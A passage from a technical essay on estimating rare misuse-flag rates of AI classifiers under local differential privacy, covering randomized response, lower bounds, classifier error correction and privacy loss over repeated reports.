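| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

*Collecting and Analyzing Multidimensional Data with Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) compared Laplace noise with an earlier method by John Duchi and colleagues. For a single number, Duchi's method is the same one-bit method on a different scale. In the worst case, x = 0.5, the one-bit method has considerably less noise than the Laplace method for ε up to 2, but the Laplace method has less once ε exceeds about 2.3.

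More elaborate methods can improve on both in the worst case. Baek, Kim and Chung (2025), in *Certifiably Optimal Mechanisms for Numerical Data under Local Differential Privacy*, calculated a minimum for the worst-case noise variance of unbiased methods. The one-bit method's worst-case variance is within 0.2% of that minimum at ε = 0.1, about 17% above it at ε = 1, and twice as large at ε = 2.

Nearly every client has x = 0 for misuse flags, so noise at that value matters more than noise in the worst case. The one-bit method has its lowest noise at x = 0, and no unbiased ε-LDP method can have less there, because such a method would also beat randomized response on yes/no flags. If the average share is at most 0.1%, the rounding adds at most 0.001 to the average noise variance per report. Laplace noise would then have lower variance only at an ε above about 40, which gives practically no privacy.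 A provider measuring something rare should therefore use the one-bit method at any ε that gives meaningful privacy.

It is less clear whether to ask clients for a share at all. If each of the 10,000 flagged clients had a tenth of its requests flagged, the average of x would be 0.01%, but the standard error at ε = 1 would still be 0.030 percentage points, three times that average. The yes/no flag has the same standard error, but the rate it measures is 0.1%, ten times as large.

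The collector could recover the lost precision by setting m = 0.1 and having clients with higher shares report 0.1. The noise shrinks in proportion to m, so the standard error falls to 0.003 points. But an automated account with every request flagged would then count as if only a tenth were, so the estimate would be too low whenever such accounts exist. The collector also has to choose m before seeing any data.

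### Estimates below zero

The formula in step 5 gives a negative number whenever the share of yeses falls below 1 − θ. Some negative estimates are expected when the true rate is close to zero, because an unbiased estimate sometimes falls below the true rate. Warner mentioned in a footnote that estimates can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but considered this unlikely in large samples.

For rare flags, even 10 million reports may not be a large sample in that sense. In the running example at ε = 1, the rate of 0.1% is more than three standard errors above zero, so the estimate would be negative in about one week in 2,000. If the classifier flagged a more serious kind of misuse on only 1,000 clients, or 0.01%, the standard error would still be about 0.030 percentage points, and the estimate would be negative in about 37% of weeks.

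An estimate that −0.02% of clients broke the rules looks like a mistake on a dashboard, so an engineer may replace negative values with zero. *Post-Processing in Local Differential Privacy* (2025) lists this rule as Base-Pos. The rule is sensible for a single week because the true rate can't be negative, so raising a negative estimate to zero always brings it closer to the truth. With 1,000 flagged clients, the typical error (root mean squared error) falls from 0.030 to 0.022 percentage points.

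Averaging the weekly estimates after negative ones have been set to zero tends to overstate the rate. Setting them to zero reduces the errors that would pull the average down but leaves the errors that push it up. *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation with Consistency* (2019) calls the result "a systematic positive bias".

| True rate | Long-run average of raw estimates | Long-run average with negatives set to zero |
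|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.012% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.018% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the first row, a provider with no flagged clients would report about 1,200 in an average week. Averaging over more weeks doesn't remove this bias. Over a year of weekly reports at a steady rate of 0.01%, the average of the raw estimates has a standard error of about 0.004 percentage points. The average of the corrected estimates varies even less from year to year, but it centers on a value nearly 80% too high. Leaving out the weeks with negative estimates would raise the average further, to 0.028%.

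No correction that keeps the estimate from going negative can remove the bias entirely. *Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative Mechanisms for Differential Privacy* (2021) proves that for Laplace noise, every such correction leaves some bias in the worst case. The same is true of randomized response. If the true rate is zero, an estimate that is never negative must always be zero to be unbiased. But the same counts of yeses are possible whether or not anybody has a flag, so the estimate would have to be zero for every count, which is too low when the true rate is above zero.

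The provider can avoid the problem by storing and averaging the raw weekly estimates, including the negative ones. If the average is below zero, the provider can publish zero along with the upper end of the confidence interval.

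## Why the error grows as privacy is tightened

In the running example, tightening privacy from ε = 1 to ε = 0.1 raises the standard error of the estimated rate from 0.03 to 0.32 percentage points. The larger error is three times the rate itself, so the collector could not tell whether any client had a flag.

### The 1/(nε²) law

Each flagged client raises the expected number of yeses by 2θ − 1, where θ is the probability that a client sends its true flag. This increase equals (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is close to ε/2 when ε is small. The count also varies by chance, typically by about √n/2 for n reports when ε is small, because every report is then nearly a fair coin flip.

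To turn an error in the count into an error in the rate, the collector divides by n and by ε/2:

standard error ≈ (√n/2) ÷ (nε/2) = 1/(ε√n).

The noise variance is therefore about 1/(nε²). The exact formula, e^ε/[(e^ε − 1)²n], differs from this by less than 0.1% at ε = 0.1 and by less than 10% at ε = 1.

In the running example at ε = 0.1, the collector would expect 4,750,208 yeses if nobody had a flag. The 10,000 flagged clients add about 500, while chance moves the total by about 1,580. At ε = 1, those figures were 4,621 and 1,400, so tightening privacy removes about nine-tenths of the signal but barely changes the scatter.

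The number of reports the collector needs varies with the inverse square of ε, so halving ε quadruples it. The middle column of this table gives the number needed to estimate a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the rate.

| ε | Reports needed | Standard error with 10 million reports (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 133,000 | 0.001 |
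| 4 | 2 million | 0.004 |
| 2 | 18 million | 0.013 |
| 1 | 92 million | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 392 million | 0.063 |
| 0.1 | 10 billion | 0.32 |

At ε = 0.1 the collector would need more reports than there are people on Earth. Central differential privacy avoids most of this loss.

At large ε, the variance added by the noise shrinks much faster, roughly as e^−ε/n. For a rare flag, it falls below the ordinary sampling variance once e^ε exceeds about 1/p, which for p = 0.1% means an ε of about 6.9. By Bayes' rule, a client who reports "yes" at this ε has about a 50% chance of actually being flagged. These two thresholds roughly match for any rare flag, so a provider cannot make the noise unimportant and still leave flagged clients with much deniability.

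A provider with 10 million clients might accept a value of ε in between. At ε = 2, the standard error is 13% of the rate, and a client that sends "yes" has a 0.7% chance of being flagged. At ε = 4, the standard error falls to 4% of the rate, but the chance rises to 5%. Companies that have deployed LDP have faced the same choice. *Locally Private Histograms in All Privacy Regimes* (Canonne and Gentle, 2024) reports that the need for accuracy has made fairly large values of ε common, far from the original rule of thumb that ε should be well below 1.

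### Why rare flags are harder

As the rate p falls, the sampling variance shrinks but the privacy noise does not. Almost all of that noise comes from unflagged clients, who send false yeses however few clients are flagged. If the behavior is 10 times rarer, keeping the standard error at a tenth of the rate therefore takes 10 times as many exact reports, or about 100 times as many noisy ones.

| Flagged rate | Exact reports needed | Reports needed at ε = 1 |
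|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 930,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 92 million |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 9.2 billion |

Researchers often describe the accuracy lost under LDP as a reduction in effective sample size, with n noisy reports equivalent to about nε² exact ones. That rule omits constant factors and is suited to questions on which people are fairly evenly divided. For a rare flag, n noisy reports are equivalent to only about nε²p exact ones. The 10 million reports in the running example are equivalent to about 10,800 exact reports at ε = 1 and about 100 at ε = 0.1. A random sample of 100 clients would include an average of only 0.1 flagged clients.

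Duchi and Ruan (2018), in *The Right Complexity Measure in Locally Private Estimation*, showed that a collector who knows flags are rare cannot design a private method that does well at low rates by doing badly at high ones. They measured how hard a particular true rate is to estimate by how well any private method could distinguish it from the hardest alternative. For a yes/no flag, this implies a squared error of at least a constant divided by nε², and the constant is the same whether p is one half or one in a million. Randomized response comes within a constant factor of this limit. They also proved the bound for several weaker definitions of privacy, so relaxing the guarantee to one of those would not bring back the advantage of a low rate.

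### Why no cleverer method escapes

Randomized response is the best yes/no method when each client adds its own noise without outside help. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, proved a lower bound on the error that also covers adaptive designs, in which the collector uses early reports to decide how later clients should add their noise.

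Their argument turns estimation into a guessing game between two possible worlds. Suppose that in one world no client has a flag, and in the other each client has one with probability 0.1%. A collector who can estimate the rate accurately can tell which world produced the reports. If no method can tell them apart, no method can estimate the rate to within much less than 0.1 percentage points. The proof then goes as follows:

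1. Measure how different the clients' true values are in the two worlds. The total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any event, is 0.001 here.
2. Measure how different one noisy report is in the two worlds, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average strength of the evidence that a report gives for the world it came from.
3. Show that ε-LDP limits the second quantity in terms of the first. The divergences in the two directions add up to at most min{4, e^2ε} × (e^ε − 1)² × (total variation distance)².
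4. Add up the evidence over n reports. If the total is well below 1, the collector can do little better than guess.

For small ε, the limit in step 3 is close to ε² times the squared distance. The ε is squared because most of the evidence cancels out. A single report can favor "flagged" or "unflagged" by at most ε on a logarithmic scale, but a flagged client is almost as likely to send the misleading report as the correct one, so the average evidence is only about ε × ε/2. For the same reason, one client's report is nearly useless for guessing that client's flag. *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2016) notes that a guess between two equally likely values, based on one report, is wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 0.1 that is 47.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

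With 10 million reports at ε = 0.1, the total evidence in both directions is at most 0.135 if clients add their noise independently. If both worlds are equally likely beforehand, any such method must therefore name the wrong one at least 41% of the time. Randomized response does so 44% of the time. For adaptive methods, the bound has a larger constant and guarantees only that they err at least 26% of the time, but it depends on n and ε in the same way. Adaptive methods therefore cannot improve on the 1/(nε²) law, though this bound alone would allow them a better constant.

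Such constants can matter in practice. In an experiment by Duchi and colleagues on estimating rates of drug use, replacing Laplace noise with a method designed to be optimal cut the mean squared error roughly fivefold. No such gain remains for a single yes/no flag. *Strict Optimality of Frequency and Distribution Estimation Under Local Differential Privacy* (Pan, 2026) derives the exact minimum of the worst-case squared error for any number of reports and categories, when all clients use the same kind of noise. With two categories, this minimum equals the noise variance of randomized response.

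Breaking flags down by type would make the estimates less accurate. By Pan's formula, if clients reported one of ten categories at ε = 1 ("no flag" or one of nine kinds of harm), the best possible method would have about three times as much noise variance per category as a single yes/no flag. Each kind of harm would also be rarer than flags as a whole, which would increase the relative error further.

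LDP may still be practical in some cases. Duchi and colleagues wrote that it "may be quite reasonable" for data that cannot exceed fixed limits. Without such limits, the error can fall much more slowly than 1/(nε²). A yes/no flag has fixed limits, but misuse is still hard to measure because it is rare. Canonne and Gentle encountered the same difficulty in their lower bounds for many categories, which cover both small and large ε. In the hardest datasets in their proofs, almost everyone holds the same value, as almost every client does when the flag is rare.

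### Recent work on high privacy

Research since 2025 has looked for improvements by changing what clients send and how much privacy each of them gets.

*Optimal quantum locally differentially private mechanisms in the high-privacy regime* (Yoshida, 2026) considers clients that send quantum states instead of ordinary bits. If the private data can take three or more values, then as ε approaches zero, the best quantum reports are at least 1.5 times as informative as the best ordinary ones by several standard measures. Yoshida and Masahito Hayashi had already shown that quantum reports have no advantage for yes/no data.

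A more practical option is to let clients choose their own ε. The best method for estimating an average in *High-Probability Bounds For Heterogeneous Local Differential Privacy* (2025) is still randomized response or Laplace noise, with the collector giving more weight to less noisy reports. Suppose 1 million of the 10 million clients accept ε = 2 and the rest insist on 0.1. Those million alone give a standard error of 0.043 percentage points, and adding the other 9 million only reduces it to 0.042. The estimate would depend almost entirely on the clients who accepted ε = 2, so it would be useful only if their flagged rate were typical.

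*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) applies the idea to published text, to estimate what share of a collection came from a language model without identifying which texts did. A secret key sorts every possible text into "green" or "red", and the model is slightly more likely to return green ones. In one version, the model returns any green text it draws, but returns a red text only with probability e^−ε and otherwise usually draws again. Each text then carries a single noisy bit, so nobody has to send a report.

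On a standard language-modeling task at ε = 1, this watermark had a mean squared error of 0.0019, or a typical error of about 4 percentage points. In a test with 100 essays at ε = 2, the typical error was about 11 points. Randomized response with 100 reports at ε = 2 would have an error of about 4 points, but it can add noise to every answer, whereas a watermark cannot alter the texts that people write themselves. An error of several points may be tolerable when estimating what share of student essays a model wrote, but it is far too large for measuring a behavior that occurs in one case in a thousand.

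### Protecting only the yes

The lower bounds assume symmetric LDP, which protects a "no" as strongly as a "yes". Most people would not mind a provider knowing that they had no flag. *Context-Aware Local Differential Privacy* (Acharya, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2019) defines a form of privacy that allows for this by setting a separate limit for each pair of true values. Its example is a survey about drug use, where people who have never used drugs sometimes say "yes" to protect those who have.

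If only the "yes" needs protection, the best method is Mangat's proposed improvement on Warner's. Flagged clients always send "yes", and unflagged clients send "yes" with probability e^−ε and "no" otherwise. A "yes" is then e^ε times as likely from a flagged client as from an unflagged one, which is the same limit as before. Acharya and colleagues proved that no other method with this one-sided protection does better on any measure of usefulness that can't be raised by scrambling the answers further.

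The collector corrects the observed share of yeses ŝ in the same way as before, by subtracting e^−ε and dividing by 1 − e^−ε. The variance of the result is

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/n + (1 − p)/[n(e^ε − 1)].

For a rare flag this is about 1/[n(e^ε − 1)], or 1/(nε) when ε is small, instead of 1/(nε²). The saving is a factor of about 10 at ε = 0.1 and almost disappears at ε = 4:

| ε | Reports needed, randomized response | Reports needed, Mangat's method |
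|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 million | 1.96 million |
| 2 | 18 million | 16 million |
| 1 | 92 million | 58 million |
| 0.5 | 392 million | 154 million |
| 0.1 | 10 billion | 950 million |

The gain comes from the "no" reports. At ε = 0.1, about 90% of unflagged clients send "yes", so only about 950,000 of the 10 million reports are "no", with a standard deviation of about 930. The 10,000 flagged clients never send "no", which lowers the expected number by about 950. This drop is about as large as the standard deviation, whereas under randomized response the flagged clients' effect was only a third of the standard deviation. The estimate is still too imprecise for the running example, where the standard error would be 0.097 percentage points for a rate of 0.1%.

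The method pays for this by making every "no" a proof that the classifier flagged nothing on that client. It therefore fails ordinary ε-LDP at every ε. (The coin-flip survey, which fails for the same reason, is in fact Mangat's method with ε = ln 2, or about 0.69.)

One week of such reports reveals little about the flagged clients, since most of the others also send "yes". Over time, though, more and more unflagged clients rule themselves out by sending a "no", which flagged clients never do. Suppose the same 10,000 clients have a flag every week, and every client draws new noise for each report. At ε = 0.1, about 65,000 clients would never have sent a "no" after a year, including all 10,000 flagged ones. At ε = 1, seven weeks would be enough to narrow the 10 million clients to about 19,000, more than half of them flagged.

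Randomized response also reveals more with each report, but much more slowly for a typical client. At ε = 0.1, a client flagged every week would send about 27 yeses in a year, and a client never flagged would send about 25. Chance typically moves either count by 3 or 4, so the two would largely overlap.

A provider could use a method between these two. Acharya and colleagues give the best method for any pair of limits, so the "yes" can keep ε = 0.1 while the "no" gets a looser limit of 2. Unflagged clients then send "no" about 10.8% of the time and flagged clients about 1.5%. A "no" lowers the odds that the client had a flag by a factor of at most 7.4, but it no longer proves that the client had none. The collector would need about 1.1 billion reports, which keeps most of the saving from Mangat's method. Repeated reports remain a problem, because a client that almost never sends "no" still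 stands out after enough weeks.

### AlignDP and rare categories

*AlignDP* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes treating rare categories separately in telemetry from language models, the usage records that software sends back. Its main purpose is to stop outsiders from using released data to copy or fine-tune a model. A category counts as rare if its share is below a threshold, set at 1% in the tests. Clients send common categories with RAPPOR noise, while an aggregator withholds the estimates for rare ones. Gaikwad describes the protection of rare categories as "effective zero-ε", which would mean that a report revealed nothing.

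This description does not fit local differential privacy (LDP). In AlignDP's procedure, a client with a rare category sends it unchanged. If "flagged" is the rare category, a flagged client would always send it and an unflagged client never would, so the report does not satisfy LDP for any finite ε. Any protection depends on trusting the aggregator that receives the report.

Gaikwad supports the claim with a bound of exp(−2n(α − μ)²), where α is the threshold and μ is the category's true share. This is a standard limit on the probability that a category with share μ will appear by chance to have a share above α. It does not limit what a report reveals about the client that sent it. The bound shrinks as n grows because the collector's count becomes more accurate. In the running example the bound is e^−1,620, effectively zero, yet an aggregator that received the unchanged reports could count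 the 10,000 flagged clients.

AlignDP also overstates the privacy guarantees for common categories. Basic RAPPOR gives each category one bit, sets the bit for the client's category to 1 and the rest to 0, then flips each bit with probability p_f. AlignDP gives ε as ln[(1 − p_f)/p_f], which is 1.10 at the tested value of p_f = 0.25. But changing a client's category changes two bits, so the correct ε is twice as large, 2.20. The error formula that Canonne and Gentle list for RAPPOR contains ε/2 for the same reason.

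AlignDP also gives an upper limit of p_f(1 − p_f)/n, or 0.19/n, for the variance. This is the variance of the observed share before the collector corrects it for the noise. The correction divides the share by 1 − 2p_f, which divides the variance by (1 − 2p_f)². Pan gives the general formula, and *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation via Joint Randomized Response* (2025) gives the equivalent for counts. Under both formulas, the variance is 0.75/n, four times AlignDP's limit.

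Another inconsistency is that the estimator fits a different method, in which each client sends a single category, either its true one or a random one. The notes on AlignDP's code also describe that method. With the 20 categories used in the tests, the estimator's probabilities imply an ε of about 4.1. The estimator also subtracts slightly too little, so it would give an average of 0.08% for a category that nobody used. This error hardly matters for a category with a 10% share, but it is almost as large as the whole flagged rate in the running example.

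Even with these formulas corrected, AlignDP would not suit a provider that wants to measure rare misuse. If the flagged rate were 0.1%, the provider would learn only that it was below the 1% threshold. In the tests, which simulate 1,000 users and four rare categories with a share of 0.25% each, success means that the published estimates do not reveal the rare categories. AlignDP also requires categories to be classified as rare before anyone reports, even though the provider is trying to find out how common they are.

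Lowering the threshold below 0.1% would make the flag a common category, and clients would then report it with ordinary RAPPOR noise. At p_f = 0.25, the provider would need about 75 million reports to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the rate, using only that category's bit. With randomized response on a single yes/no flag, the provider would need about 14 million reports at the same true ε of 2.20.

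## From the flagged rate to the misuse rate

With enough reports, randomized response can give a provider a precise estimate of how many clients its classifier flagged. But the classifier also makes mistakes, and when misuse is rare, even a tiny false-positive rate can produce as many false flags as true ones.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Sensitivity, written t, is the probability that the classifier flags a client on which misuse took place that week. The false-positive rate, written f, is the probability that it flags a client on which none did. Medical papers usually report specificity instead, which is 1 − f.

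If the misuse rate is m, clients with misuse contribute mt to the flagged rate and all other clients contribute (1 − m)f:

p = mt + (1 − m)f = f + m(t − f).

Solving for m gives

misuse rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the share of people who test positive. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in the same way and notes that it fails when t = f, because a positive result is then equally likely with or without the disease.

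The correction for privacy noise has the same form. The provider subtracts the expected false yeses, then divides by the gap between the two probabilities. It knows these probabilities exactly because it sets them, but it can only estimate t and f.

Suppose the classifier in the running example has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. A flagged rate of 0.1% then means a misuse rate of (0.1 − 0.05)/(90 − 0.05), or about 0.056%.

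| Clients | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With misuse | 5,003 | 556 | 5,559 |
| Without misuse | 4,997 | 9,989,444 | 9,994,441 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier is right about 99.95% of the clients without misuse, yet half of its flags are wrong.

### The effect on privacy noise

Dividing by t − f also magnifies the noise in the flagged rate:

Var(m̂) = Var(p̂)/(t − f)².

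These error rates increase the variance by 24% and raise the standard error at ε = 1 from 0.030 to 0.034 percentage points. A sensitivity of 50% would quadruple the variance.

Subtracting the false positives increases the relative error more, because it removes nearly half of the estimate and none of the noise. The standard error is 30% of the flagged rate but 61% of the misuse rate. To reduce it to a tenth of the misuse rate at ε = 1, the collector would need about 369 million reports, four times as many as for the flagged rate.

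In the invented week described earlier, the collector estimated a flagged rate of 0.125%, with an interval from 0.066% to 0.185%. After the correction, the estimated misuse rate was 0.084%, with an interval from 0.018% to 0.15%, or roughly 1,800 to 15,000 clients. In about one week in 20, the estimated flagged rate would fall below f, making the estimated misuse rate negative.

### When the error rates are uncertain

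Those figures depend on the provider knowing the false-positive rate exactly. If it knows only that the rate lies between 0.03% and 0.07%, the same 10,000 flags are consistent with very different amounts of misuse.

| False-positive rate | Misuse rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.078% | 30% |
| 0.05% | 0.056% | 50% |
| 0.07% | 0.033% | 70% |

Collecting more reports or raising ε does not narrow this range. At ε = 8 the collector could measure the flagged rate to within about 0.001 percentage points, but the misuse rate could still be anywhere from 0.033% to 0.078%. A provider that holds every prompt and counts its flags exactly has the same uncertainty, although it can check the flags by reading the flagged prompts.

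Uncertainty about sensitivity matters less here. With f fixed at 0.05%, raising the assumed sensitivity from 80% to 95% lowers the estimated misuse rate from 0.063% to 0.053%.

Standard confidence intervals can leave out uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* considers four ways to calculate an interval for the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Three treat sensitivity and specificity as known. The fourth, Rogan and Gladen's own method, allows for uncertainty in both but relies on a normal approximation and performs poorly.

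A provider that knows nothing about the false-positive rate f can still limit the range of possible misuse rates. False flags cannot outnumber all flags, so f can be at most about 0.1% in the running example. If sensitivity is 90%, the misuse rate is then between zero, if every flag is false, and about 0.11%, if none is. This conclusion is weak, but it would refute a claim that 1% of clients were misusing the model.

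Comparisons between weeks are safer if the error rates stay the same, because subtracting one week's flagged rate from another's cancels f. But f still distorts percentage changes. If the flagged rate rises from 0.1% to 0.12%, flags have grown by 20% but misuse has grown by 40%.

### Measured accuracy of deployed classifiers

Companies often report precision, the share of flags that are correct. In the notation above, precision equals mt/p, so it depends on how common misuse is as well as on the classifier. The running example's classifier would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set in which half the cases are misuse, but it has a precision of 50% on the example's real traffic.

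OpenAI addresses this gap in the model card for its new image classifier, which detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A model card describes how a developer built and tested a model. This one, published on November 16 (OpenAI, 2026), has a section on precision in live traffic. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier.

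OpenAI tested the classifier on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be right. A company that switched tools would therefore see its flagged rate fall by almost half even if the amount of abuse stayed the same.

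Three companies that tested the classifier early reported different measures of its performance, none of which is a false-positive rate. At fal, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which may reflect the company's rules on bans as much as the classifier's precision. SafetyKit measured sensitivity and found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children.

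Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen Claude's conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a new version on live traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025. They present this as a reduction in false positives, and most of it probably was. But the flagged rate includes any correct flags, so 0.05% is only an upper limit on the false-positive rate.

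People paid to attack the classifiers found one serious weakness over roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but a provider couldn't use the result as the sensitivity in the formula, because ordinary misuse may look quite different from attacks by paid experts.

Zhang and colleagues report a 1% false-positive rate for Claude's self-assessment at the setting where it catches 78% of what the stronger classifier flags. It catches 94% of the high-priority conversations. If 0.056% of conversations involved misuse, about 96% of the flags would be wrong at those error rates. That would make the flags a poor basis for a count, though it may be acceptable when a second check follows. Comparing the self-assessment with another classifier also cannot reveal mistakes that both make.

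A provider also has to convert error rates per conversation into error rates per client. If a harmless client holds 20 conversations a week and the errors are independent, a weekly false-positive rate of 0.05% per client allows one false flag in 40,000 conversations. With a false-positive rate of 1% per conversation, the classifier would wrongly flag about 18% of harmless clients every week.

### Somebody has to read the prompts

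To measure t and f, a provider needs cases for which it knows the right answer. If those cases come from real traffic, someone normally has to read them.

A provider with access to the prompts can limit how many it reads by measuring precision, the share of flagged cases that are misuse. Since precision is mt/p, the misuse rate equals p × precision/t, which doesn't require an estimate of f. If precision is 50%, reading 100 randomly chosen flagged cases would measure it with a standard error of 5 percentage points, or a tenth of its value.

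Under local differential privacy, the provider doesn't know which clients' prompts to read. At ε = 1, a client that sends "yes" has only a 0.27% chance of a true flag, so the provider would have to inspect about 37,000 such clients to find 100 flagged ones. If it had permission to do that, it would have little reason to add noise to the reports.

Sensitivity is harder for every provider to measure, because the missed cases are among the unflagged clients. Reviewers who open only flagged conversations never see them. In the running example, only one in 18,000 unflagged clients has misuse.

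Providers use real traffic to build classifiers as well as to test them. OpenAI has a moderation model that other developers use to screen text and images, and it describes the data collection and labeling behind that model as "production-informed". A developer whose model runs entirely on people's phones would have no such traffic to use.

### Substitutes for reading everyone's prompts

The provider can best estimate the false-positive rate, f, from users who consent to share their conversations. Suppose 200,000 clients agree. The classifier would wrongly flag about 100 of them in a week, and reviewers could count these mistakes by reading only the flagged cases. The count would typically vary by about 10 through chance. Allowing for twice that variation, f would lie between roughly 0.04% and 0.06%. If the flagged rate were exactly 0.1%, the misuse rate would then lie between 0.044% and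 0.067%.

This works even if nobody who misuses the model volunteers, as long as the harmless volunteers resemble other harmless clients, which they may not. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. On Anthropic's traffic, those systems flagged 0.073% and 0.038%. These rates differ by a factor of almost two, so a provider couldn't correct both systems with the same adjustment.

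Volunteers are much less useful for measuring sensitivity, since people planning a crime are unlikely to volunteer. A provider can partly fill this gap by having a language model write thousands of forbidden requests and counting how many the classifier catches. The resulting estimate applies to real misuse only if real offenders write similar requests. It will also be too high for a classifier trained on prompts generated in the same way, as Anthropic's was. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early prototype, trained largely on synthetic examples, that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Its developers had deliberately made it strict, but they could not have learned how strict it was on real harmless prompts by testing it on invented ones.

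Fixed test sets have the same weakness, and their labels may also be wrong. OpenAI compared its GPT-Image-2.5 image generators with ChatGPT Images 2.0 on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, and warned that the automated policy labels may contain errors and that the findings apply to that test set.

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* addresses the problem of estimating prevalence when no test is reliable enough to serve as the standard. One method epidemiologists use is to give two imperfect tests to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population yields three independent figures: the share positive on both tests, on only the first and on only the second. Together these give six equations for six unknowns, which are each test's sensitivity and false-positive rate and each population's prevalence.

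A phone could run two classifiers and report both answers with noise, without anyone reading the prompts. The method assumes that, given the true answer, the classifiers err independently and have the same error rates in both populations. Language models trained on similar data probably share many mistakes, and the calculation would count some of their shared false positives as misuse. Cunningham and colleagues found that errors on jailbreak attempts were more independent when a language-model classifier was paired with a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity, than when it was paired with another language-model classifier. A probe would therefore be a better second test, but the method requires fully independent errors. Reporting one of four possible combinations of answers also adds more privacy noise than reporting a single flag.

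At business customers, staff who already have access to the prompts can check the flagged ones. For example, staff who review alerts under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could tell the provider how many flags were correct without sending any text. This would measure the classifier's precision for those customers, but it wouldn't reveal misuse that the classifier missed, and it has no equivalent for millions of private phones.

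### Why error rates shift

*From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of pandemic surveillance, notes that the Rogan–Gladen estimator is asymptotically unbiased when the test's characteristics stay constant. A misuse classifier's characteristics can change whenever the AI model's users change, so even a careful validation can go out of date.

The original constitutional classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. If 10,000 clients in the running example, or 0.1% of the total, each began asking one GPQA-style chemistry question a week, they would add about 2,600 false flags a week at the GPQA error rate. If the provider kept using the old value of f, its estimated misuse rate would rise by half.

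Sensitivity also varies between groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that OpenAI's main CSAM signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card, so overall sensitivity depends on whose images are in the traffic. According to ROOST, the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not yet tested it on video.

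In a new language, a classifier may miss forbidden requests phrased in ways absent from its training data and wrongly flag harmless expressions. Anthropic included translated examples when it trained the original constitutional classifiers. Translations may lack the slang and local references that people use, so a provider entering a new market would need to test the classifier on text from that market.

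Heavier use can raise the false-positive rate even when the users and the classifier stay the same. If harmless clients doubled their number of conversations, each would be about twice as likely to be falsely flagged in a week. The flagged rate in the running example would rise from 0.1% to about 0.15%, and the provider's estimate of misuse would double.

Updates to the classifier can cause the largest jumps in the flagged rate. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut the number of biology requests its safeguards blocked on that model by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives. A chart of biology flags would have shown a sharp drop that week even if users had asked the same questions.

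Clients can send the classifier's version number with each noisy report so that the collector can correct each version separately. The collector learns nothing about the flag from the version number as long as every client on the same version reports. But it needs new values of t and f for each version. Phones also install updates at different times, so for a while the collector has fewer reports for each version.

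## Repeated reports and a rate that changes

A provider can notice shifts like these only if it keeps collecting reports, but each new report reveals a little more about the client that sent it. A level of noise that gives good privacy for one week may therefore give very little over a year.

### How privacy loss adds up

Suppose a client draws new noise for each of T weekly reports. The draws are independent, so the probability of the whole series is the product of the probabilities of the individual reports. Changing the client's flag in one week changes that week's probability by a factor of at most e^ε, and changing it in every week changes the product by a factor of at most e^(Tε). By this rule, which researchers call composition, T reports at ε each can use up to Tε of one person's privacy budget.

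At ε = 1 per report, weekly reports add up to a total ε of 52 over a year. In that time, a client with a flag every week would send about 38 yeses and a client with no flags about 14, and chance typically moves either count by only about 3. If the collector started with odds of 1 to 999 that a client was flagged, it would typically need about 15 weeks of reports to judge the constantly flagged client more likely flagged than not.

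At ε = 0.1, a year costs at most 5.2. That is the worst case, in which all 52 reports point the same way. Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Amplification by Shuffling*, state a standard theorem that sets such unlikely series aside. Except with a small probability δ, T reports cost at most

ε√(2T ln(1/δ)) + Tε(e^ε − 1).

If δ is one in a million and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a total privacy loss of 4.3 after a year instead of 5.2, and about 17 after ten years instead of 52. At ε = 1 it gives more than the plain sum, so it doesn't help. With 10 million clients, a one-in-a-million exception could still affect about ten of them.

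### One request or a whole history

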